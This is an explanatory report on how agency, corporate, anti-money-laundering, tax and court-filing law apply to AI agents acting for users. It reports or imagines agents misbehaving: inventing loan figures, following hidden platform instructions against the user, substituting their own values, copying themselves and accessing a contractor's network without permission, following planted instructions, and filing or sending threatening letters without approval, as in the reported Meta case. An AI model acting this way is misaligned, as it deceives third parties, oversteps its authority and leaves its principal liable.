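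They would also have to decide how careful an AI agent should be. As Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), legal agents must act with the care and competence normal for their type of work, and with more if they have special skills. By analogy, a specialist tax program would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant preparing the same return. Kolt worries that this would discourage large developers from building specialist agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose products might be less safe. One solution would be to hold a general assistant to the specialist standard whenever its maker advertises it for tax returns.

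### Wrongs that require an intention

Some legal claims depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. If Ruth's agent invents a higher income for her loan application, the bank cannot easily claim fraud, because no human meant to deceive it.

Ayres and Balkin propose two ways around this problem. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could ignore intention and ask whether the people who made and used the program behaved reasonably. The bank's case would then depend on whether the maker had done enough to stop the agent from inventing figures, and whether Ruth should have checked the form. Ayres and Balkin think users should check for false statements while AI models still make them often, but may be able to rely on more accurate models later.

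They argue that the law considers human intentions partly to protect freedom, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may keep useful things to themselves. A program has no such freedom to protect. But Ruth or the maker, not the program, would pay any damages, and fear of that could affect how they behave. The argument is therefore more convincing for a company that sells millions of agents than for someone who uses one to fill in a form.

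In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also want courts to treat some AI conduct as intentional, depending on a list of factors. They argue that this would achieve the practical aims of legal personhood without granting it. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Gervais and Nay separate whether AI is a legal person from who is responsible for what it does. California's law does the same, since it stops people from blaming AI but doesn't give AI any legal status.

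### A duty of loyalty for makers

Neither proposal deals with an agent that works well but serves someone other than its user. Riedl and Desai explain how this could happen. The company that offers an agent usually gives it hidden instructions as well as the user's request. Under rules that OpenAI published in February 2025, its models should follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A hidden instruction to favour one bank could therefore override Ruth's request for the best savings rate.

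A conflict can also arise without a secret payment. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that buys a record player from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the agent learned in training. Some users would approve, but a human agent who did this without asking would be putting his own values before the principal's interests.

Kolt discusses several possible duties, including telling users about conflicts of interest and keeping their information confidential. A stricter rule would presume that an agent is disloyal unless there is an explanation of how its actions served the user. If Ruth's agent chose a bank that paid the agent's maker a commission, the maker might have to produce the rates the agent had compared. The maker could do that much more easily than Ruth could prove that a hidden instruction existed.

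Riedl and Desai put more emphasis on training AI agents to be loyal and to disclose whom they work for. They suggest that courts may hold developers liable for hiding this information from outsiders. They think good industry practice can protect companies in court. For example, eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system that included alerts for counterfeit goods, which helped it win a case brought by the jeweller Tiffany. Training might prevent many disputes, but when it failed, Ruth would have a claim only if the law placed the duty of loyalty on the maker.

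### Agents that copy and split

All these proposals depend on finding the person or company responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this will become difficult. They imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that apparently approved the connection.

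It is unclear how many agents this story involves. The copies started out identical but received different tasks, while models from different companies worked together on a single task. An agent can also change gradually as its maker replaces the model and its memory grows. Researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, so inspecting the software does not show how many agents there are.

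Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect each action to a human being, which they call "thin" identification. They also want "thick" identification, which finds the group of programs that share a set of goals, so that a penalty affects the right ones. They illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour.

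### The A-corp

One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own but AI programs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities when they set it up.

Suppose Ruth registers an A-corp and puts $5,000 into it. The program in charge receives a secret digital key that lets it act for the company. It can issue limited permissions to other programs, so that one copy can only compare savings rates while another can pay bills of up to $200. Before accepting a payment, a bank would check the program's credential against a public registry. A $3,000 payment from the bill-paying copy would fail because it exceeds the $200 limit.

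Anything a program did with a valid credential would count as the A-corp's act. The A-corp could not argue that one of its programs had exceeded its authority, since the law would not recognise the programs as separate from the A-corp. Investigators could trace a payment to Ruth even if the copy that made it no longer existed.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve the problem of thick identification too. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and a court could take these from an A-corp that broke the law. The program in charge would therefore have a reason to share control only with programs whose goals matched its own. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money.

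This is a prediction about companies that do not yet exist. The article links to a simulation in which AI models respond to legal penalties, but that is weak evidence of how they would run a company for years. A program that has only a few minutes of work may also have little reason to protect the A-corp's future assets.

Arbel and colleagues think registration would eventually have to be compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its credentials beforehand, and a seller of illegal goods may prefer not to. They would require AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and would require businesses and platforms to check the agents' credentials. People acting for themselves would face no new checks. A shop would normally see only the A-corp's identity, not Ruth's, although investigators could find out who she was.

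They suggest three possible penalties:

- A business that failed to check an agent's credentials could share liability for the harm.
- Unregistered agents could lose access to the legitimate financial system.
- Anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties.

A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This seems a better place to start, because banks already check their customers' identities, while a small shop facing shared liability might block all AI agents.

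### Companies with no human members

US law may already allow software to run a company with no human owners at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, bases this argument on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose owners are called members. He describes four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain program decides.
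3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The program would control a company that could own property and make contracts, and it would not have to be especially intelligent to do so. Regulators could still restrict the company, and the state could seek to dissolve it.

The last step is the most controversial. Under the uniform act on which more than 20 states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern (2019) explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change this default. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement.

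The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not allow an LLC to continue without members, even if a literal reading of the statutes might permit it. Bayern replies that a founder could avoid the problem by creating two LLCs that own each other and then leaving both. He also doubts that anyone would have good grounds to challenge such a company. For instance, someone who sold it a house should not get the house back just because software made the purchase.

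Bayern may be right about what the statutes permit, but the company he describes lacks an A-corp's main safeguard, a human owner on record. Shruti Rajagopalan similarly argues, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can legally be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. A company run only by software would have legal status but no human officeholder.

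### What if the company has no money?

Both kinds of company could leave victims unpaid. Suppose Ruth's A-corp holds only $500 when its agent causes $20,000 of damage to a stranger's property. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so Ruth would normally lose the $500 and the stranger would bear the other $19,500. An owner who expected damage claims could set up many A-corps with very little money in each.

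Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would remain liable for their own wrongdoing. If Ruth had told the agent to cause the damage, the A-corp would not protect her. A maker that had designed the agent carelessly could be liable too. Courts can make owners pay a company's debts if they have used the company to hide fraud, mixed its money with their own or given it too little money to operate responsibly. Businesses could also refuse to deal with an A-corp that had too few assets.

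These replies are least convincing when the victim is a stranger and the owner has done nothing obviously wrong. A stranger cannot check an A-corp's finances before an accident, and courts do not always make owners pay when a company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued a man who had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that the owner was not personally liable merely because the company's assets and insurance might not cover the claim.

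Arbel and colleagues accept that experience may justify stricter rules, including unlimited liability for owners. That would protect victims better, but it would discourage people from registering unless the law required them to.

Bayern's company has no current owner to pursue. A victim could sue the founder for designing the program carelessly, or try to recover assets that someone had moved out of the company to avoid paying. Otherwise, the victim could claim only what the company still owned. People already set up companies with almost no money, as Bayern could fairly reply, but those companies usually have a human manager who risks personal liability for taking part in a wrong. That threat disappears when software makes all the decisions. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whose work Arbel and colleagues discuss, would ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful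 mainly for crime.

Compulsory insurance would protect victims more reliably than suing owners afterwards, because the money would be available before anything went wrong. It could apply to either type of company, but the required amount would have to reflect the harm an agent could cause. The taxi in *Walkovszky* carried the $10,000 of insurance that the law required.

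## What do know-your-customer rules check when software is the one acting?

Know-your-customer rules are mainly about the person or company that owns an account, not the software that operates it. If Ruth's AI agent applies for an account at a new bank, the bank must establish who Ruth is, but the US identification rule does not require it to find out whether she or a program filled in the application. If she gives the agent the login to an account she already has, the bank usually does not have to check anyone's identity again.

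Banks must also watch for suspicious payments for as long as an account is open. Monitoring may expose a thief who has taken over an agent, but it will rarely catch an agent that has misread its instructions.

### Opening an account in the United States

The US rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main law against money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, administers it. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must obtain four things from Ruth before it opens her account:

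1. Her name
2. Her date of birth
3. Her home or business address
4. Her taxpayer identification number, which for most Americans is their Social Security number

The bank must then verify her identity within a reasonable time. Its procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", so it doesn't need to be certain. It can look at a document such as a passport, or compare her details with a credit agency's records. It must also check whether she is on the government's lists of suspected terrorists.

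An AI agent with access to Ruth's files could supply all four details correctly. A match with a credit agency's records would show that the details belong to a real person, but not who entered them. Thieves with stolen details exploit the same weakness, so many banks also ask online applicants for a live photograph of their face. Ruth would probably have to take part to provide the photograph, but the federal rule doesn't require one.

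If the bank can't form a reasonable belief about who Ruth is, its procedures must cover when to refuse or close the account and when to report a suspicion to the government. It must keep her details for five years after the account closes, and a description of how it checked them for five years after writing that description. It doesn't have to record which device or software submitted the application. If Ruth later denied applying, the bank's security logs would probably be more useful in court than its identification file.

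The bank could not simply leave these checks to the agent's maker. It may rely on another financial institution's checks only if a federal regulator supervises that institution and the institution certifies its anti-money-laundering programme every year. Few AI companies would qualify. The bank could hire an AI company to carry out the checks, but it would still be responsible for them.

### Who owns and controls a company

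A second US regulation, the Customer Due Diligence Rule of 2016, requires banks to identify the "beneficial owners" of most companies that open accounts. These are any individual who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, such as the chief executive.

This would cause trouble for Bayern's proposed company with no human members. The rule allows a company to have no one who owns 25% of it, but the bank would still need the name of a human manager. If software made all the decisions, the company could not truthfully give one. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose has at least one human owner on record, although that owner might also have to take some responsibility for managing it.

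The rule also requires the individual who opens the account to certify that the ownership information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, so a program can fill in the form, but a person must certify it. The bank can usually accept the answers unless it has reason to doubt them, so a dishonest founder might falsely name a friend as manager without being caught.

These checks matter more now that the federal government has eliminated most of its own requirements for US companies to report their owners (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). For many companies, the bank may be the only institution that asks who owns them.

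### Who is the customer if someone else fills in the form?

US regulators answered this question for human agents in 2004. According to FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, when someone uses a power of attorney (a document that authorises one person to act for another) to open an account for a competent adult, the customer is the named owner of the account and the person holding the power is "merely an agent".

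If Ruth's nephew opened a savings account for her in this way, the bank would have to verify her identity but not his. It would probably still ask to see the power of attorney, to protect itself in case he had no authority. By analogy, Ruth is also the customer if an AI agent fills in the form, and treating the agent as her tool gives the same result.

If Ruth has lost the mental capacity to manage her affairs, the nephew becomes the customer instead, and the bank must verify his identity. An AI agent could not take his place, because the definition of "customer" that BankersOnline reproduces refers to "an individual who opens a new account" for someone who lacks capacity.

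The same definition covers an individual who opens an account for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". If Ruth tried to open an account in her AI agent's name, the bank could treat her as the customer under this wording. The rules therefore make it hard for software to hold a US bank account without a person or company behind it. They do much less to identify who operates the account day to day.

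In 2002, regulators proposed requiring banks to identify everyone with signing power over an account, but they dropped this from the final rule. A bank may still have to look into the people who control a company's account, but only if it can't verify the company's identity by other means.

### The international standard and the EU regulation

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects more. Its Recommendation 10 covers identifying customers and beneficial owners, understanding why a customer wants the account, and monitoring how they use it. Under the official note to the recommendation, a firm must also verify that "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer" is authorised, identify that person, and verify their identity. A bank following this standard would check both the nephew's passport and his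 power of attorney.

FATF's standards do not bind banks directly, so their effect depends on national law. A directive already obliges EU countries to impose this requirement. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which will apply directly to banks from 10 July 2027, repeats the requirement and lists the details banks must collect.

The phrase "any person" probably does not include software. The table compares some of the details the EU regulation requires for a person or company acting for a customer with the closest equivalents for a program.

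| Detail | Ruth's nephew | The agent's maker | The program itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Full name | Company name and legal form | A product name that many users share |
| Origin | Place and date of birth, nationality | Country of creation and registration number, if available | Perhaps a version number |
| Address | Usual home | Registered office | A laptop or server, which may change |
| Proof | Passport or approved electronic identity | Company records | Perhaps a cryptographic key |

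Even a careful record of an AI agent's identity would soon be out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone would need to record to identify an agent that a firm has deployed, including the model and its version, the tools it can use, its login permissions, the system it runs on, the person accountable for it and the time at which all this was true. While a passport identifies a person for years, an update to the model could change how the agent behaves overnight.

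The bank could instead treat the maker as the "person" acting for Ruth. This is most plausible if the maker's servers hold her login and send instructions to the bank. The bank would then have to identify the company and verify that Ruth had authorised it. It could check the company once for all its users but would need to confirm each customer's permission separately. A practical advantage of this reading is that it gives the authorities a company to investigate.

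If the program is only Ruth's tool, nobody is acting for her, so the bank has no one else to identify and no authority to verify. The standard would then require less checking of software with full control of her savings than of a nephew who pays one bill.

### When the agent arrives years later

Suppose Ruth opened her checking account in 2018 and gave an AI agent the login in 2026. The US identification rule applies when a person opens a new account, and it excludes existing customers if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. The agent could therefore open a savings account for her at the same bank without triggering a new identity check. The same is true of rolling over a certificate of deposit, which regulators count as opening a new account.

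Under FinCEN's guidance, a person who becomes a co-owner of an existing account counts as a new customer, so if Ruth made her nephew a joint owner, the bank would have to verify his identity. An AI agent with her password may have almost as much practical control over the money, but the bank has no similar duty when she shares the password.

Banks have fewer occasions to check companies again than they once did. They used to have to identify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened another account. In February 2026, FinCEN limited this duty to three situations, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026):

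- The company opens its first account.
- New facts cast doubt on the ownership information the bank already has.
- The bank's own risk procedures require another check.

FinCEN proposed on 17 November to write this change into the regulation. The law firm WilmerHale welcomes it in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), arguing that collecting the same information repeatedly has little value. That is reasonable if the owners haven't changed. But the change also removes an occasion when someone at the company had to certify who was in charge, which might have prompted the bank to ask about software. The proposal's other two changes concern owners' immigration status and Social Security numbers. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

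The EU regulation sets a firmer timetable, under which banks will have to update customer information at least every five years, and every year for higher-risk customers. But a bank that confirmed Ruth's address would not discover her AI agent unless it also asked who was using her login.

Some payments don't require opening an account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that software can already trade through cryptocurrency wallets without passing a bank's identity checks. In June, US regulators proposed requiring identification programmes for issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. But FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) describes a duty to identify "account holders" with the issuer. Software that received tokens from someone else's wallet might never open an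 account with the issuer.

### What transaction monitoring can catch

The anti-money-laundering regulation in eCFR requires a US bank to monitor accounts for suspicious transactions and to update its customer information where the risk justifies it. The bank must generally send FinCEN a suspicious-activity report within 30 days of detecting a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. A transaction can be suspicious if it seems to involve criminal money, or if it is out of character for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

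If a thief hijacked Ruth's agent and sent $40,000 of her savings through a series of new accounts, this system might well flag the transfers. It would probably miss the agent's $3,000 payment to a company with a name like her electricity supplier's, because the amount is below the reporting threshold and an ordinary payment to an ordinary company does not look like a crime. A report would not get her money back, since it goes to the government and the bank is not allowed to tell her about it.

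AI agents may also make monitoring less accurate. Banks' systems often compare each payment with the customer's past behaviour and with patterns common among criminals. Suppose Ruth used to log in twice a month in the evening, and her agent now logs in every day at 3 a.m. and completes each form in two seconds. If the agent moves her savings every week to get a better rate, her account may start to resemble one that criminals use to pass money along. If she has limited the agent to $200 per payment, it might split a $1,000 bill into five payments, which could look like an attempt to avoid detection. The bank might freeze her account even though nothing was wrong.

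The bank could adjust its system to expect this behaviour, but that would make it easier for a thief's software to blend in. An agent that pays the same four bills on the same day each month is also more predictable than most people, so the bank could more easily notice a fifth payment. But it would first have to distinguish the agent's logins from Ruth's.

At the conference that American Banker covered, Cognizant consultant Athinathan said banks are held back because they check identity only at login and because rules limit how they share fraud warnings. She recommended that banks supplement their current yes-or-no checks with software that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. This would help with stolen logins, but a bank could learn little from that estimate about whether Ruth wanted her agent to choose a particular account.

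A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 might push banks to think about agents earlier. Banks would have to update their risk assessments when they introduced new products or served new types of customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A bank that built a payment channel for AI agents would probably have to update its assessment. The duty is less clear when customers share their passwords with software without telling the bank.

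### What "know your agent" means

Companies that sell identity technology call the missing check "know your agent" (KYA). Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) describes it as establishing an AI agent's identity, authorisations and permissions, much as know-your-customer checks do for a person. Athinathan uses the term for her list of checks, which also covers the customer's intention. Gong treats it as part of a wider system that also includes monitoring, human intervention and rules on liability.

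The available products check different things. Billions, a company that uses blockchain technology, gives an AI agent an encrypted identifier that other people and organisations can make public statements about. From these statements, Ruth's bank might learn who built the agent and whether others trust it. They would not show that Ruth had allowed the agent to move her savings, unless one of them was a permission from her that the bank could verify.

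Hsu, a former head of the US regulator of national banks, and colleagues focus on how an agent behaves. They want firms to state how much an agent can do alone, where it operates, which actions it may take and what controls limit it, so that others can test those claims. They say that no published standard explains how to describe an agent's permissions in a form that outsiders can test. Until one exists, two products marketed as ways to "know" an agent could give a bank quite different information.

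Comparing know-your-agent (KYA) checks to know-your-customer rules can mislead. Those rules are legal duties to identify someone whom the authorities can fine or prosecute. KYA checks serve the same purpose only if they identify a person or company responsible for the program.

### What regulators said in 2026

Regulators are asking many of the same questions as the vendors, but their main statements in 2026 do not impose a specific duty to identify a customer's AI agent.

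The UK has gone furthest in describing what such a system would need. In July, its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review calls for a digital identity for the human who grants authority and a separate "Agent ID" for the software, but doesn't propose how to create the digital identity. The review also acknowledges that the UK has no definition of agent identity. *The FCA Mills Review* (Wimpory, 2026), an article for a company that sells know-your-customer software, notes that identity-checking teams are outside the review's direct scope.

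In October, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, called for clearer rules on digital verification because AI agents raise questions about delegation and liability (Liang, 2026, *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*). The same month, the FCA said it planned a framework covering agent identity and delegated authority (PYMNTS, 2026, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*).

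The FCA then set out its expectations on 24 November. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms should prepare for customers who use AI agents by working out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability they would take on by doing so. These expectations closely resemble FATF's requirement to verify authority, but the FCA has left firms to work out how to meet them.

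The UK finance watchdog was blunter with the makers of AI agents. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that makers whose products move money, arrange borrowing or give financial advice may need a licence, even if they call themselves technology providers. Licensing could partly close the identification gap, because UK money-laundering rules generally apply to payment firms. A maker that needed a payments licence would itself have to find out who Ruth was.

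US authorities have said less about customers' agents. Federal banking regulators issued guidance in April on managing the risks of banks' models, but Hsu and colleagues note that it excludes generative and agentic AI. Even if it had covered AI agents, Ruth's bank might not have learned from it how to handle hers, because the guidance concerns software that banks use themselves. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November financial officials "on opposite sides of the world" asked how to keep firms accountable for their own agents and how firms can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

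Singapore has concentrated on organisations that deploy AI agents. In January, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework that recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. Singapore's financial regulator has also consulted on guidelines for how financial firms manage AI risks, including those from agents. A company that followed the framework could trace an agent's payment to the employee responsible for that agent. Ruth's bank would not get the same information about the program on her laptop, because she has no compliance department to assign it an identity.

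## May an AI agent sign and file with a tax office, court or registry?

An AI agent may usually prepare an official filing, and in some systems it may also send it, but a human has to sign. For example, Ruth's agent can fill in her tax return, but she must check and sign it before it goes to the tax office. The rules differ on whether signers must enter their signatures themselves. A US federal court accepts a paper that an assistant submits from a lawyer's account with the lawyer's permission, while the US patent office requires signers to enter their own signatures.

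### What a signature does in a public filing

A signature on a contract shows agreement, so it can bind Ruth to terms she hasn't read. Someone who signs a tax return or a court paper is mainly stating that its contents are true as far as she knows, and the authorities can punish her if she is lying.

An AI agent cannot serve this purpose, because a court cannot fine it or send it to prison. Ruth cannot fully delegate the job either, because the statement "I have examined this return and believe it is true" is about what she has done and what she believes. If she hasn't examined the return, the statement is false, no matter who or what typed her name under it.

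Many US filings include a declaration under penalty of perjury. Someone who signs one knowing it is false commits a crime, even without taking an oath before an official. Most papers in federal lawsuits do not include one, but a judge can fine a signer who did not check the contents properly.

Public offices depend on signatures because they cannot check every fact when a document arrives. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), applicants' duty of honesty allows the office to accept some of their statements as true without further investigation.

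### Who may prepare and send a US tax return

Ruth asked her agent to prepare her return, not to file it. The table shows how far the agent can go at each step.

| Step | What the agent may do | What Ruth must do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Collect her documents and fill in the forms | Supply any facts it can't find |
| Checking | Compare figures and point out gaps | Examine the return herself |
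| Signing | Show her where to sign | Enter her own PIN or sign an authorisation form |
| Sending | Submit the signed return through an authorised company | Nothing more, once she has signed and agreed to send it |
| Dealing with questions later | Draft replies | Respond herself or appoint a qualified human |

Only authorised companies can connect directly to the filing system of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax office, so the agent cannot. An electronic return originator, such as an accountant's office, starts the submission, and a transmitter sends it. The IRS gives each of them an identifying number. Under an older edition of the IRS handbook for these companies, each must also name an individual responsible for following the rules, and the IRS can suspend or expel companies over fraud. The IRS published a new edition in January, according to its *QuickAlerts January 2026*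 (2026).

Ruth's agent would therefore have to file through a commercial tax program or website. Under the same handbook, online tax services must protect themselves against people who file fraudulent returns in bulk. An agent that completes a return in a few seconds might set off those defences even though Ruth's return is honest.

A person who prepares returns for pay needs a preparer tax identification number and must sign the return as its preparer. The IRS issues these numbers to individuals, so an AI agent can't have one. It is less clear whether the agent's maker counts as a paid preparer. The law excludes people who provide only typing or other mechanical help, and someone who answers the questions in an ordinary tax program is generally preparing her own return. An agent that reads a taxpayer's documents and decides which deductions to claim does considerably more than a typist or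 an ordinary tax program.

*In re Reynoso* (2007) would help anyone arguing that the maker of an AI tax agent is a tax return preparer. The case concerned a website that took customers' answers, chose which legal exemptions they should claim and produced completed bankruptcy forms. A federal appeals court held that the company behind the website was a bankruptcy petition preparer, a status that carries its own legal duties. Tax law defines a preparer differently, but the court's reasoning would fit an agent that makes tax decisions for a monthly fee.

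Even if the maker did count as a preparer, the federal government requires no general competence test for people who prepare returns. In *Loving v IRS* (2014), an appeals court struck down the IRS's attempt to introduce one. In June 2026, an IRS advisory committee called for preparer regulation and fraud prevention, according to *IRS advisory committee recommends AI, preparer safeguards* (Cohn, 2026).

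### Signing the return

Ruth signs an electronic return with a PIN, which can be any five digits except all zeros. The PIN alone is weak evidence of identity, since two taxpayers may choose the same one. To authenticate her, the IRS also asks for her date of birth and either last year's PIN or the adjusted gross income from last year's return. An agent with access to her files could supply all of this.

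If Ruth enters the PIN herself, she needs no further form. If she wants an electronic return originator to enter it for her, she must sign Form 8879, the signature authorisation. The IRS published a draft of the December 2026 version in June. It keeps a strict order of events:

1. The originator copies five totals from the return onto the form, including her income, her total tax and any refund.
2. Ruth checks the return, including the bank account for the refund.
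3. She declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined the return and that it is "true, correct, and complete".
4. She signs the form and sends it back to the originator.
5. Only then may the originator transmit the return. It keeps the form for at least three years and doesn't send it to the IRS unless asked.

Software can generate the PIN if Ruth agrees, and the originator can use a computer program to apply its own signature to the form. Ruth may also sign electronically, but the signature has to be hers. The check on the bank account matters because someone could try to divert her refund by planting instructions in a document the agent reads.

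The rules don't directly address an agent that types the PIN at Ruth's own keyboard. She could argue, as with contracts, that the agent was her tool. But the IRS does not let a husband enter his absent wife's PIN, and it would be strange to give a program more freedom than a spouse. The only clear way for someone else to enter her PIN is through an originator, which requires her signature on Form 8879.

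Suppose the agent enters a PIN and files without asking Ruth. Under *Beard v Commissioner* (1984), a document counts as a valid return only if the taxpayer has signed it under penalty of perjury, so Ruth's return might be invalid. If it is, she could owe a late-filing penalty of up to 25% of any unpaid tax, and the usual three-year limit on the IRS's power to demand more tax wouldn't start to run. She might also struggle to prove that she didn't sign the return, because the law presumes that the person whose name is signed to a return signed it.

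### If Ruth signs without reading

A more likely problem is that the agent asks Ruth to sign and she does so without checking the return. Suppose the agent left out $340 of interest from her savings account, and she pays tax at 22%. She owes another $74.80, plus interest on the unpaid tax. If the IRS decides she was negligent, it can add a penalty of 20% of that tax, or about $15.

She is unlikely to face prosecution. Signing a false return carries up to three years in prison, but it is a crime only if she acted wilfully and did not believe the return was true. An honest belief that the agent got it right would normally protect her, although she would still have falsely declared that she had examined the return. A court would be less forgiving if she had suspected an error and deliberately avoided checking.

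Ruth probably couldn't avoid the negligence penalty by blaming the software. In *Bunney v Commissioner* (2000), a taxpayer blamed his tax program, and the US Tax Court rejected the argument because such software is only as good as the information people put into it. That reasoning fits an agent less well, because the agent finds and enters the information itself. But Ruth could have noticed the missing interest, and the declaration she signed required her to check.

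Human tax professionals cannot hand over their responsibility to AI either. The IRS office that oversees them says technology is "not a substitute for professional judgment", in a bulletin quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* dates the bulletin to 24 June 2026. The bulletin applies existing duties to AI and is addressed to practitioners, not to taxpayers like Ruth who use an agent at home.

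If the IRS later questions the missing interest, Ruth can use Form 2848 to appoint a representative. The representative must be an individual with the right to practise before the IRS, such as a lawyer, an accountant or a close relative. Her nephew is not a close enough relative to qualify, and her AI agent is not an individual. A representative can sign a return for her only in limited circumstances, such as illness or a long absence abroad. Form 8821 lets a taxpayer share her tax records with a company, so the agent's maker could receive Ruth's records, but it could not argue her case.

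### Filing in a US federal court

Lawyers file federal court papers through personal electronic accounts. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing counts as a lawyer's signature if it is made through her account with her authorisation and her name is in the signature block. The rule does not require her to submit the filing herself. Assistants commonly file for lawyers, and Rule 5 would not stop an AI agent from doing the same, although a court's own terms may forbid lawyers to share their logins.

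Because the lawyer must have authorised the filing, a draft that an agent submitted without her approval would have no valid signature. The court would have to strike it unless she promptly corrected the omission. She might find it hard to persuade the judge that she hadn't authorised the filing, since the court's records would show only that it came from her account.

Rule 11 makes the lawyer responsible for the contents of a filing, no matter who submits it. By presenting a paper to the court, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments have a proper basis and that the factual claims have, or will probably have, evidence to support them. The US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a signing lawyer cannot leave this inquiry to a trusted colleague. An AI agent can help her find mistakes, but a court is unlikely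 to accept its approval in place of hers.

### People who sue without a lawyer

People who represent themselves must sign their own papers, and Rule 11 applies to them too. In federal court they may file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it. Otherwise, an AI agent can write every filing, but someone has to deliver it on paper.

Many people without lawyers already use AI to write their filings. Two studies found text that looked AI-generated in more than 18% of such filings, according to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Detection of AI-generated text can be wrong, and it cannot show whether the person read the filing before signing.

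In a South Carolina case, Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business, gave an AI agent made by Meta access to his Facebook pages. Meta's systems flagged the agent as a hacker and locked his accounts. A lawsuit filed in his name in a county court on 16 November 2026 sought $75,000 from Meta. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Thomas as saying of the agent, "She filed the whole lawsuit herself," and reports that he said he had done nothing in the case.

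His remarks do not make clear who signed the complaint or how it reached the court. South Carolina's version of Rule 11 requires a person without a lawyer to sign his own pleadings, and his signature certifies that he has read them. If Thomas signed the complaint without reading it, that certification was false. If the agent added his name without his approval, Meta could argue that the complaint was unsigned, though a judge would probably let him sign it late.

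The agent acted much more freely outside the court. Koebler reports that it complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, contacted the FBI, sent threatening legal letters to Meta and faxed the White House. But when Senator Tim Scott's office needed permission to handle Thomas's personal information, Thomas signed the privacy release himself. Raw Story's *Trump ally in court after his rogue AI's complaint campaign* (2026) notes that the form lists "Baby Mia — AI assistant to Joe Thomas" as someone the office may share updates with. This arrangement is sensible because it makes the agent a point of contact without treating it as the person who gave permission.

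Thomas also thinks that the agent should have "a right to be heard" in court. But federal law and most state rules let people present their own cases or use a lawyer, and the agent is neither a party nor a lawyer. New York judges objected to a milder use of AI in March 2025, when Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an appeal, played a video in which an AI-generated man began to present his argument. They stopped it within seconds because he hadn't told them that the speaker was not real.

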